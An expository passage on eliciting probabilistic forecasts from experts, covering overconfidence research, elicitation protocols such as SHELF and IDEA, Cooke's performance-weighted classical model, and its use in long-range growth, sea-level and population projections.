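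*Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (Richard Carson, 1997) listed some 30 surveys in which people offered more for a larger benefit, so the flat result for birds isn't typical of all such surveys. But a survey can pass this test if payments rise even slightly, so Carson's list doesn't show that people respond enough. How much they should respond is also debatable, because people don't have to value 200,000 birds a hundred times as highly as 2,000.

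Probabilities allow a stricter test, since the chance of an event within six months includes the chance of it within three. Kahneman suggested such a test to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran forecasting tournaments with Barbara Mellers. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) reports that ordinary participants gave Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria a 40% chance of falling within three months and a 41% chance of falling within six.

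These answers are consistent only if a government that survived the first three months would have less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three. Superforecasters, people with top records in the tournaments, did better, answering 15% for three months and 24% for six. Mellers and colleagues (*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters*, 2015) also found them more sensitive to scale than other forecasters, though not perfectly sensitive.

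### The constant-risk check

To test a set of answers for scale insensitivity, the organiser needs the same event judged over two time spans. If the risk is the same every year, the probability $P(t)$ over a short span $t$ determines the probability over a longer span $T$:

$$P(T) = 1 - \bigl(1 - P(t)\bigr)^{T/t}$$

The median answers of RAND's war-prevention panel were a 10% chance of a major war within ten years and a 25% chance within 25 years. These answers are roughly consistent with each other if the risk is constant over time. A 10% chance of war in ten years means a 90% chance of avoiding it, so the chance of avoiding it for 25 years is 0.9 to the power of 2.5, or 77%, which leaves a 23% chance of war.

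A single number can express how strongly the answers respond to time:

$$k = \frac{\ln\left[\ln\bigl(1-P(T)\bigr) / \ln\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\right]}{\ln(T/t)}$$

It is 1 if the risk is constant and 0 if the forecaster ignores the time span altogether.

| Forecasters | Short span | Long span | Long-span figure under constant risk | $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND panel on a major war | 10% in 10 years | 25% in 25 years | 23% | 1.10 |
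| Superforecasters on Syria | 15% in 3 months | 24% in 6 months | 28% | 0.76 |
| Other forecasters on Syria | 40% in 3 months | 41% in 6 months | 64% | 0.05 |

The RAND panel's good result shows that its answers were consistent with each other, but not that they were accurate. The comparison is also a little unfair to the Syria forecasters, because the same RAND panel judged both time spans, and people who see both questions can adjust one answer to fit the other. To test whether people notice the time span on their own, the organiser should give each span to a different, randomly chosen group.

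Constant risk is the wrong standard when there are good reasons for the risk to change. A forecaster might reasonably give a machine that needs many years of development a 2% chance of being built within five years and a 40% chance within 20, although constant risk would imply only 8% within 20. Conversely, a government in an acute crisis may be much safer once the crisis has passed. If an event depends on an election or the expiry of a treaty, most of the probability belongs to a single date.

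A forecaster may also be unsure how large the risk is. Suppose someone thinks that zero risk and a 20% risk per decade are equally likely. The chance of the event is then 10% over ten years and 21% over 25, close to the constant-risk figure of 23%. Over a century it is 45%, compared with 65% under constant risk. Each decade without the event makes the risk-free possibility more likely, so the total rises more slowly.

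If half the members of a panel hold one of these views and half hold the other, the panel's mean also fails the check, even though every member believes the risk is constant. Comparing each member's own two answers avoids this problem.

### The same person, calibrated or overconfident

Asking for quantiles and asking for the probability of a stated value produce different distributions, though they should produce the same one. Tversky and Kahneman had one group give either the 10% or the 90% quantile for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group received the first group's median answers and judged the odds that each lay above the true value. Their median odds were 3 to 1, rather than the 9 to 1 expected if the format made no difference.

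The people who produced quantiles were overconfident, since events they had called 10% likely happened 24% of the time. Those who judged probabilities were slightly too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

*Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Juslin, Wennerholm and Olsson, 1999) found that the same person can look well calibrated when judging probabilities and very overconfident when giving ranges. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found much less overconfidence when people chose between two answers than when they gave ranges, which were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. Asking for the lower and upper limits in separate questions reduced the overconfidence, and also asking for a median reduced it further.

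*The Naïve Intuitive Statistician* (Juslin, Winman and Hansson, 2007) offers the explanation that people recall a few similar cases and assume these represent all such cases. Suppose someone estimates a country's population by recalling four comparable countries, picked at random, and using their smallest and largest populations as the limits of a range. The country's population will fall within that range only 60% of the time on average. But the share of the four countries with more than 50 million people matches, on average, the share among all comparable countries. A small sample therefore gives roughly the right probabilities but too narrow a range.

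The pattern has exceptions. In Murphy and Winkler's temperature experiments, the five forecasters who gave quantiles were better calibrated than the four who judged probabilities for ranges of fixed width. Asking about stated values can also bias answers, because each value can act as an anchor. An organiser who asks for the chance of more than 11 billion people in 2100 may get a better-calibrated answer, but also suggests that 11 billion is plausible.

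### The SRI interview

Analysts at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a research and consulting organisation in California, developed a face-to-face interview to reduce these biases. Spetzler and Staël von Holstein (1975) describe its five stages in *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis*.

First, the interviewer explains the purpose and finds out whether the expert has a reason to slant the answer. For example, a manager may treat a sales forecast as a promise. Next, they define the quantity so precisely that a clairvoyant could state its value without asking what they meant. "World population in 2100" fails this test until they agree on a day and on whose count to use. These stages are based more on common sense than on experiments, although the clairvoyant test might have caught some of RAND's ambiguous questions.

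In the third stage, the interviewer asks what the expert's judgment is based on and looks for likely anchors, such as last year's figure or an official plan. The expert also describes how very high or low values could arise. Experimental evidence supports looking for reasons to doubt one's answer. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, had people answer two-option questions and write down reasons before stating how sure they were. Calibration improved when people wrote a reason against their chosen answer, but not when they wrote one in favor.

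The interviewer then asks for the numbers, starting with the extremes so that a best guess won't act as an anchor. For values in between, the expert chooses between two bets, one on the quantity and one on a color of a two-colored spinning disc. The interviewer adjusts the sizes of the colored sectors until the expert finds the bets equally good. The expert's probability is then the share of the disc covered by the color in the bet.

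The experiments on format support asking about stated values, but the evidence for starting with the extremes is poor. In an experiment by Selvidge (1975), reviewed by Lichtenstein and colleagues, 8% of true values fell outside people's 98% ranges when they gave the median and quartiles first, compared with 16% when they gave the extremes first. This is only one experiment, but it goes against both the interview's rule and the theory behind it.

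At the end, the interviewer plots the answers and asks whether the expert would bet on them. An experiment by Hession and McCarthy (1974) suggests that checking for consistency can do harm. They urged 37 graduate students to make sure that the range between their quartiles held half of their probability. Most of the students who changed their ranges made them narrower, and 47% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. A consistency check makes the numbers match the expert's beliefs, so it can't correct overconfidence in those beliefs.

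A more elaborate procedure doesn't always reduce overconfidence. In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983) tried a method that made people compare how much they knew about different questions and put less emphasis on producing numbers. Their participants were about as overconfident as those in earlier studies.

### The four-step question, SHELF and IDEA

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, designed a question that makes use of format dependence. The expert answers four questions in order:

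1. What is the lowest the value could realistically be?
2. What is the highest it could realistically be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

In the last step, experts judge a range they have already produced. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that experts were less overconfident with this question than when they had to give limits for a fixed confidence level, such as 80%.

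The organiser then adjusts everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert gives 9 and 12 billion as the limits for world population in 2100, with a best guess of 10 billion and 60% confidence. The usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 80/60, which gives an 80% range of 8.7 to 12.7 billion. This multiplier is a convention. If each side of the expert's distribution were shaped like half a normal curve, the multiplier would be 1.52 instead of 1.33, and the range would be 8.5 to 13.0 billion. The convention can therefore make the range too narrow and restore some of the overconfidence that the question was meant to remove.

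The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) for groups that can meet. The experts read a shared summary of the evidence and practise on other questions. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a median and quartiles, and a facilitator shows everyone the curves fitted to these judgements. After a discussion, the group agrees on a single curve representing what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them.

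Experiments on anchoring give good reason to have experts write their first answers privately, so that one expert's number doesn't anchor the others. There is much weaker support for asking the group to agree on what an impartial observer would believe. This lets experts agree on a curve without giving up their own opinions, but a persuasive member can still sway the final curve, as Gordon and Helmer feared in 1964. An organiser who keeps the private curves can at least show how far the agreed one has moved from them.

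IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) set out the steps in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation Using the IDEA Protocol*. Experts research the question and answer it alone, using the four-step format for quantities. They then see one another's answers without names and discuss the evidence, the wording and the reasons for differences. Finally, each expert privately gives a second answer, and the organiser averages the second answers, whereas SHELF requires the experts to agree.

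Hemming and colleagues also tested the protocol on questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers soon became known. They reported that the second answers were generally better than the first. But showing experts each other's answers anonymously could also create more agreement than their knowledge justifies, as it did among Dalkey's students.

Many protocols begin with training, and the evidence for it is fairly good on short-run questions. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, tested a course of less than an hour in a four-year series of geopolitical tournaments and found that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over an untrained group. It is less certain how far such gains carry over to other kinds of question. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave people repeated feedback on their calibration and found that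 the benefit extended modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Practice questions should therefore match the real ones as closely as possible in subject and format. For a question about world population in 2100, for example, experts could practise by giving ranges for countries' past populations.

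## Weighting experts by test questions, from the 1980s on

Practice questions can train experts, and if the organiser knows the answers, they also show how good each expert is. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to the experts who did better on these "seed" questions. He called his method the classical model because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that classical statistics can test. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that analysts have since used it for nuclear accidents, food-borne diseases and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

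Seed questions come from the experts' own field, but the experts must not know the answers. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200.

### The calibration score

Each expert gives 5, 50 and 95% quantiles for every seed question. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for a calibrated expert the truth falls into them with probabilities $p$ = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The organiser counts how often it fell into each and turns the counts into shares $s_i$. With $N$ seed questions, Cooke (2016), in *Cross Validation of Classical Model for Structured Expert Judgment*, measures the mismatch as

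$$D = 2N \sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The sum is known as the relative information of $s$ with respect to $p$. It is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and an empty interval adds nothing to it. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large:

$$C = P\left(\chi^2_3 \ge D\right)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which $D$ follows closely when there are many questions. A score near zero means the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

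Suppose two invented experts answer ten seed questions:

| | Truth below 5% quantile | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above 95% quantile | $D$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if calibrated | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For Expert A, the two outer intervals each contribute 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.069 and the two inner ones each contribute 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = −0.047. The total is 0.044, and multiplying by 20 gives 0.89. The same steps give 15.0 for Expert B, whose 90% ranges missed the true value six times out of ten.

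Expert A's 0.83 is the highest score possible with ten questions. An expert whose ranges contained all ten true values, five above the medians and five below, would score only 0.55, because a calibrated expert should miss about once. The chi-squared curve is only approximate with so few questions. Exact counting gives 1 for Expert A and 0.0015 for Expert B, so the ranking is unchanged.

### Information, the cut-off and the weights

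An expert could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also scores informativeness. For each question, the organiser finds the smallest interval that contains the truth and every expert's quantiles, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. The information score measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than a flat one over that interval. If $r_i$ is the share of the interval's length that lies in the expert's $i$-th range, the score for one question is

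$$I = \sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{r_i}$$

If a question asks for a country's population, and the panel's answers and the true value run from 10 to 60 million, the extended interval is 5 to 65 million. Expert A gives quantiles of 20, 35 and 50 million, which divide that interval into four equal parts, and scores 0.37. Expert B gives quantiles of 27.5, 35 and 42.5 million and scores 0.95, because B's range is half as wide.

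An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, with the information score averaged over all the seed questions, provided that calibration reaches a cut-off $\alpha$:

$$w = \begin{cases} C \times I & \text{if } C \ge \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } C < \alpha \end{cases}$$

If the two experts' average information scores are also 0.37 and 0.95, Expert A gets 99.4% of the weight without a cut-off and all of it with a cut-off of 0.05. Expert B is 2.6 times as informative, but Expert A's calibration score is about 460 times as high. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, so information matters mainly between experts who are about equally well calibrated. He also proved that with a cut-off the rule is proper in the long run.

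The organiser then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. The theory requires a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. Some organisers use 0.05, a customary threshold in statistics. Others try every value and keep the one that gives the pooled distribution the best score on the seed questions, which often leaves a single expert with all the weight.

Cooke's model shows each expert's calibration separately, so the organiser can see who is overconfident. This is a good reason to use it instead of the simpler method of adding up each expert's Brier or quantile scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) makes a weaker argument against adding up scores, using coin tosses as an example. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each toss gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, so the error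 can't be detected from the total. But an expert who had said 90% would have scored far better on the 100 heads, so the totals would still have ranked the two correctly.

### Do the weights beat a simple average?

Colson and Cooke found that weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in all but one of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, when scored on the same seed questions that set the weights. This is weak evidence for weighting, because the weights had been fitted to those answers. A fair test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to score the combined forecast.

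Robert Clemen ran the first such test in 2008, holding back one question at a time. Weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same procedure on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for weighting, but the advantage was no longer significant when they extended the analysis to 40 studies.

Cooke objects that holding back one question makes the test biased against weighting experts by performance. If ten coin tosses give five heads, an expert who gave heads an 80% chance and one who gave it 20% have done equally well, so the pool gives heads 50%. If the organiser holds back one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as good on the remaining nine tosses. The pool then gives heads 68% and does badly on the missing tail. The bias is real in this example, but it depends on the experts being tied. When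 one expert is clearly better, removing one answer barely changes the weights.

Cooke also disputes Lin and Cheng's arithmetic. For a space debris study, they gave the weighted pool a score of 0.000006, while Cooke and a colleague had published 0.25.

Later tests held back more questions. Eggstaff and colleagues (2014) tried every possible split. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and averaged the results over all the ways of choosing them, and Cooke and colleagues extended this to 49 studies. Some of the studies appear in more than one row:

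| Test | Seed questions held back | Studies | Studies in which weighting won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 14 | 9 |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 62 | 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 20% | 33 | 26 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 20% | 49 | 42 |

If weighting made no difference, it would do better in 26 or more of 33 studies by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke co-wrote the two most favorable tests, but he has put the data online for others to check.

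The weighted pools outperformed the equally weighted ones because they were narrower. Among the 33 studies, they were about twice as informative. However, their average calibration score on the held-back questions in the 49 studies was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The better choice depends on the purpose, and a planner may prefer the wider range for a forecast of 2300, where the main worry is overconfidence.

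The test may also overstate how well the weights perform. In a study with ten seed questions, holding back 20% leaves two for the test. Two answers can hardly show that a range is too narrow, but the score still rewards narrow ranges in full. When Colson and Cooke held back half the questions, weighting did better in 22 of the 33 studies, a result with a 4% probability under chance. They attribute the better result when 80% of the questions set the weights to more stable weights, which probably explains part of it.

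Weighting improves single best guesses only slightly. Cooke and colleagues compared three predictions on 570 seed questions. The unweighted average of the experts' medians typically missed by 1.65 times as much as the weighted pool's median and 1.46 times as much as the equally weighted pool's median. These ratios imply that the equally weighted pool's error was only about 13% larger than the weighted pool's, even on questions that had helped to set the weights. Most of the gain came from pooling the experts' whole distributions rather than averaging their medians. On the ground beef question, the 48 experts' medians averaged 533, while both pools had medians close to the true 200.

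### Are the differences between experts luck?

Weighting makes sense only if some experts are consistently better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling panels. For a panel of 15, they randomly dealt the 15 answers to each question to 15 imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of real people's answers. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the real experts differed only by luck, a real panel should look like a typical scrambled one.

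Luck usually didn't explain the differences between experts. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled panels, and luck alone would produce only two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues still expect that luck could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

The evidence was strongest for the very low calibration scores, which scrambling reproduced less well than the very high ones. This makes sense if some people habitually give ranges that are too narrow. Seed questions are therefore probably better at exposing overconfident experts than at finding the single best one.

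### Economic growth to 2300

Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, applied the model to forecasts of economic growth over almost three centuries. It combined these forecasts with population projections to 2300 to estimate the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Much of that damage occurs long after the emission.

The appendix in *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes the survey. Ten economists, including Daron Acemoglu, Robert Gordon and Chad Jones, took part in 2019–20. In video interviews of about two hours, they answered four practice questions, learned the answers, and then answered 11 seed questions without looking anything up. Six of the seed questions were about average growth and its yearly variation in China, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa from 1980 to 2017. One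 was about the average error of the US Congressional Budget Office's five-year growth forecasts. The other four were about the cost of starting a business and the time needed to enforce a contract in low-income and high-income countries.

The economists then gave 1, 5, 50, 95 and 99% quantiles for income per person in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300. A spreadsheet converted their growth rates into income levels, which was sensible because people judge compound growth badly.

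One economist declined the scoring and counted only in the equally weighted results. The other nine scored as follows:

| | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.706 | 0.673 | 30.0% |
| Expert 2 | 0.399 | 0.829 | 20.9% |
| Expert 3 | 0.008 | 0.894 | 0 |
| Expert 4 | 0.197 | 0.659 | 8.2% |
| Expert 5 | 0.215 | 1.094 | 14.8% |
| Expert 6 | 0.327 | 1.131 | 23.3% |
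| Expert 7 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 2.8% |
| Expert 8 | 0.018 | 1.087 | 0 |
| Expert 9 | 0.0003 | 0.727 | 0 |
| Weighted pool | 0.492 | 0.457 | |
| Equally weighted pool | 0.370 | 0.266 | |

Six of the nine experts passed the 0.05 cut-off. This was a good result, since about three quarters of the 530 experts in the 49 earlier studies would have failed it. Choosing the cut-off that gave the best score would have put all the weight on Expert 1. Rennert and colleagues preferred 0.05 because, at that cut-off, removing any one expert changed the pooled forecast by much less than the experts differed from one another.

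The weighted pool scored higher on both measures, but the difference in calibration, 0.49 against 0.37, is too small to matter. Its meaningful advantage was narrower ranges. In a companion survey on greenhouse gas emissions, equal weights scored slightly higher on calibration than the team's chosen weights, 0.64 against 0.62, but again gave wider ranges.

The weights of the six who passed look more precise than they are. Experts 1 and 4 were almost equally informative, yet Expert 1 received nearly four times the weight. Cooke's formula implies that Expert 1, who scored 0.706 on the 11 questions, had one true value fall outside the 90% ranges and the other ten split evenly around the medians. Expert 4, who scored 0.197, had none fall outside, but eight of the 11 were on the same side of the medians. An expert with perfectly placed medians would see a split at least that uneven 23% of the time,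 so Expert 4 may have been unlucky.

The scrambling test supports this doubt. When the team scrambled the growth panel, 86% of the scrambled panels had a higher average calibration score than the real one, and no measure of calibration reached the usual 95% threshold. The experts differed clearly only in how wide their ranges were. Rennert and colleagues conclude that the differences in performance did not arise by chance, but their figures don't justify this for calibration, which determines most of the weight. With only 11 questions, though, the test could have missed a real difference.

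### Limits for the later centuries

The weighted pool's 98% range for average growth in income per person from 2020 to 2300 was −0.6% to 4.4% a year. Over those 280 years, the low end would leave income per person at less than a fifth of its 2020 level, and the high end would multiply it by about 170,000.

The team also fitted a statistical model of growth to historical data, and it produced even more extreme results. Some simulated countries grew by more than 5% a year until 2300, which implies an average income of more than $10 billion per person. Others shrank by more than 1% a year and lost over 90% of their income.

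Rennert and colleagues therefore set limits on growth for each time span. For spans of up to 150 years, they looked up the fastest and slowest growth that any country had sustained. Over 50 years, the extremes were 7.0% a year in Equatorial Guinea and −2.4% in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Few countries have longer records, so the team also used the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles of the survey's weighted pool, which were −0.88% and 5.1% a year. For each span, they applied the looser of the two limits and reset any simulated value beyond it to that limit. This changed less than 1% of the values in each tail.

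The adjustment is small, but it relies on the experts' judgment of extreme quantiles, which the seed questions tested least. Those questions covered only the 5, 50 and 95% quantiles. The economists never stated a 0.5% quantile, so that figure depends partly on the shape of the curves between and beyond their answers. Alpert and Raiffa's students were badly overconfident about such extreme quantiles.

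### Does skill on seed questions carry over to 2300?

Every test of the classical model described so far used seed questions, because the answers to the target questions rarely become known. Cooke and colleagues concede that the advantage of weighting might not extend to the target questions if experts' scores depend on something peculiar to the seed questions.

Some of an expert's calibration on test questions is likely to carry over to forecasts. An economist who gives ranges that are too narrow for 11 facts about the past will probably do the same for the future, because the habit has little to do with the subject. This supports giving little or no weight to Expert 9, whose calibration score was 0.0003.

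Knowledge is less likely to carry over. Someone can know what it costs to start a business in poor countries and have no special insight into whether growth will continue in the 23rd century. Two economists could have identical seed scores and hold opposite views on that question, and the model would give their views equal weight. Seed scores also don't show whether experts widen their ranges enough for distant dates, so an economist who is well calibrated about 1980–2017 could still be badly overconfident about 2300. In Pickhardt and Wallace's simulated factory, overconfidence grew within three simulated days.

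Like simple averaging, weighting can't correct an error that all the experts share. Rennert and colleagues found no sign of rival schools of thought in the panel's answers to the seed questions, which makes the pool stable but doesn't rule out a shared mistake.

Organisers could partly test this by asking the same people for forecasts five, ten and 30 years ahead, then checking later whether the original seed scores predicted who did well. If the scores lost their predictive value as the span grew, that would be a strong reason to use equal weights for 2300.

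### A few scored experts or many unscored ones

A scored panel needs long interviews and carefully chosen questions, so it is usually small. Rennert and colleagues put the useful size at about six to 20 experts. The alternative is to send a few questions to everyone in the field and not score the answers.

Horton, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating global mean sea-level rise and its uncertainties by 2100 and 2300*, did this for sea level. They counted as an expert anyone who had published at least six papers on the subject in five years. There were 878 such people, and 106 took part. The survey repeated one from 2014, so it also shows how opinion had moved. For a future with very high emissions, the pooled answers for sea-level rise, in metres above the 1986–2005 level, were:

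| Survey | Median for 2100 | 90% range for 2100 | Median for 2300 | 90% range for 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.92 | 0.46–1.57 | 2.29 | 0.78–4.87 |
| 2020 | 0.93 | 0.45–1.65 | 3.29 | 0.88–7.83 |

The forecast for 2100 hardly changed, but the median for 2300 rose by a metre and the upper limit by three. Horton and colleagues link the higher upper estimates to a few influential studies suggesting that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica might collapse under their own weight. If many respondents relied on the same studies, their 106 answers contain much less evidence than 106 independent judgements would.

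A 2019 scored panel on ice sheets gave a 90% range of 0.6 to 2.4 metres of sea-level rise by 2100 under roughly comparable emissions. Its upper limit is three quarters of a metre above the broad survey's. The difference could come from the scoring, from slight differences between the scenarios, or from the panel's makeup, since it consisted of ice-sheet specialists, who were only 13% of the survey's respondents. It isn't possible to tell from the published ranges which of these explanations is right.

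The ice-sheet panel also shows how unstable the weights can be. It had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. A planner using that panel would want to see how much the forecast for 2100 changed with the choice of questions.

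A broad survey allows comparisons between groups of experts that would mean little in a panel of ten. Horton and colleagues found no relationship between forecasts and career stage, discipline or location. But their survey provides no way to tell whether respondents are overconfident, and the 12% who replied may differ from those who didn't.

Cooke and colleagues advise against mailing questionnaires to large groups when the aim is to measure uncertainty. Their objection is strongest when nobody scores the replies, but large groups can be scored, as in the CDC study, which put 14 seed questions to 48 experts. Even a few seed questions in a broad survey would show whether respondents as a group give ranges that are too narrow, although a few would not be enough to rank individuals.

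## Population forecasters attach probabilities to their projections, 1990s–2014

Population forecasters make assumptions about births, deaths and migration, then calculate the resulting population by computer, much as RAND did in 1964. They rarely ask experts for a future population total directly. Official forecasts traditionally gave no probabilities. From the 1990s on, demographers increasingly added them, using past trends, the errors of old forecasts or the judgment of experts.

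### How a projection works

Almost all forecasters use the cohort-component method. They start with the number of men and women at each age. To project one step ahead, often five years, they move the survivors into the next age group, add immigrants and the babies born to women of each age, and subtract emigrants. They then repeat the step with the new population.

In an invented country without migration, every woman lives to 75 and has one daughter. The number of women, in thousands, develops like this:

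| | Under 25 | 25–49 | 50–74 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 120 | 100 | 80 | 300 |
| In 25 years | 120 | 120 | 100 | 340 |
| In 50 years | 120 | 120 | 120 | 360 |

The population grows by a fifth even though each woman only replaces herself, because the country starts with more young women than old ones. The ages of people alive today therefore largely determine population size over the next few decades. Further ahead, the fertility assumption matters most.

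Forecasters usually state that assumption as a total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates. A rate of about 2.1, called replacement fertility, keeps a population constant in the long run if death rates are low and nobody migrates.

### Why high and low variants have no probabilities

Statistical offices usually publish a medium projection with a high and a low variant. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, list the main faults of these variants. Many vary only fertility, and they usually leave out baby booms and busts. The offices also don't state how likely the population is to fall between the high and low figures.

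The probability also changes when forecasters add up regions. A high variant for the world is the sum of the regional high variants. Suppose each of ten regions has a 10% chance of exceeding its high variant. If the regions develop independently, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. If they tend to move together, the chance is much larger, but calculating it requires knowing how strongly they are correlated.

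Variants can also give a reasonable range for one quantity and a misleading one for another. Italy's statistical office projected between 55.9 and 67.2 million people for 2050, and between 59.5 and 61.9 people over 65 for every 100 of working age. Billari, Graziani and Melilli (2012), in *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions*, turned the office's assumptions into probabilities. Their 90% range for the population was similar, at 55.1 to 68.0 million. But their range for older people per 100 of working age was 56.4 to 76.9, more than eight times as wide as the office's.

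This is probably because the office's high variant combines high fertility, high immigration and long lives. It adds people to both age groups, so the ratio of older to working-age people hardly changes. Low fertility and long lives together would raise the ratio much more, but none of the three variants combines them.

### Ranges from past trends and past errors

One way to obtain probabilities is to fit a statistical model to a country's past birth rates and continue it into the future. In a simple model, fertility changes each year by a random amount and has no tendency to return to an earlier level. If the yearly changes have a standard deviation of 0.08 children, the standard deviation after $n$ years is

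$$0.08 \times \sqrt{n}$$

After 50 years, the standard deviation is 0.57 children per woman. A country that starts at 1.7 children per woman then has a 95% range of 0.6 to 2.8, which is too wide to be of much use to a pension planner.

Real models have produced ranges just as wide. In the collection that Lutz and Goldstein edited, Nico Keilman and Dinh Quang Pham report that Joop de Beer and Maarten Alders first calculated a range of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman for the Netherlands in 2050, but preferred 1.1 to 2.3 after analysing first births, second births and so on separately. In a forecast for the United States, Ronald Lee and Shripad Tuljapurkar constrained fertility to between 0 and 4. These forecasters used past data to avoid relying on opinion, but they still needed judgment to decide which results to believe.

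A second approach is to measure how far old forecasts missed and assume that new ones will miss by similar amounts. This avoids asking experts how uncertain they are, but it requires a long record of old forecasts. It also assumes that birth rates will remain about as hard to predict as they have been.

### Asking experts for the range

Many countries have neither long statistical series nor a useful record of old forecasts. Wolfgang Lutz, Warren Sanderson and Sergei Scherbov therefore took the ranges in *Doubling of World Population Unlikely* (1997) from a group of experts who had discussed the prospects for each major world region.

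Suppose the experts expect a region's fertility to be 2.0 in a target year, with a low value of 1.5 and a high value of 2.5. If the forecasters treat this as a 90% range, the matching normal curve has a standard deviation of 0.30. The computer draws a value from the curve, say 2.2, and connects it to today's fertility by a straight line. It does the same for life expectancy and migration in every region, then runs the projection. After thousands of repetitions, the share of simulated futures with more than 10 billion people is the probability of exceeding 10 billion.

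In a 2001 update, *The end of world population growth*, the three demographers estimated an 85% chance that world population would stop growing before 2100, a 60% chance that it would not exceed 10 billion before then, and a 15% chance that it would be smaller in 2100 than in 2001. In their central forecast, population peaked at just under 9 billion in 2075 and fell below 8.5 billion by the end of the century, according to VOA's *Population Growth to Cease in 2075, Experts Say* (2001).

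The simulations also gave ranges for age groups. Lutz and Goldstein cite an 80% range of 29 to 43% for the share of Western Europeans over 60 in 2050, up from about 20%. The region will therefore very likely age, but how much is far less certain.

These probabilities depend on choices that forecasters can't check with the simulation. If they treated the experts' range of 1.5 to 2.5 as a 50% range instead of a 90% one, the standard deviation would be 0.74 instead of 0.30. They must also decide how strongly the regions' populations are correlated. For ten regions that each have an expected population of 1 billion and a standard deviation of 0.2 billion, the standard deviation of the total is 0.6 billion if the regions are independent and 2 billion if they are perfectly correlated.

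### Are the experts' ranges too narrow?

Critics objected to both the straight lines and the experts. In *New Developments in the Methodology of Expert- and Argument-Based Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (2000), Lutz, Saariluoma and colleagues reply that these are separate issues, and that choosing between straight lines and irregular paths makes only a minor difference.

A rough calculation supports using straight lines to forecast population size. If fertility follows the random yearly changes described above, the standard deviation of its average over the whole period is 58% of its standard deviation in the final year. With straight lines it is 50%, so the range for average fertility is only about 13% narrower. Straight lines are a worse approximation for school planners, who need to know about baby booms.

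A stronger objection is that experts may misjudge their own uncertainty. Billari and colleagues cite earlier findings that experts give ranges that are too narrow, particularly when recent trends have been stable, and that American experts repeatedly underestimated how far death rates would fall. *Bayesian Population Projections for the United Nations* (2014) points out that the method depends on experts' ability to state accurate limits and does not formally update those limits with data. Laboratory evidence on overconfidence suggests that many experts lack this ability. The demographers also had no test questions like Cooke's, which might have revealed the problem.

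### Arguments instead of numbers

Lutz, Saariluoma and colleagues accepted that experts can be overconfident, and proposed judging their arguments instead of relying on their numbers. They objected to the Delphi method on the grounds that neither authority nor majority agreement makes a forecast right. A varied panel would first supply as many arguments as possible about future fertility, mortality and migration, including arguments about how uncertain these are. A second group would then examine the arguments and turn those that hold up into ranges. The 1997 forecast had not used this procedure.

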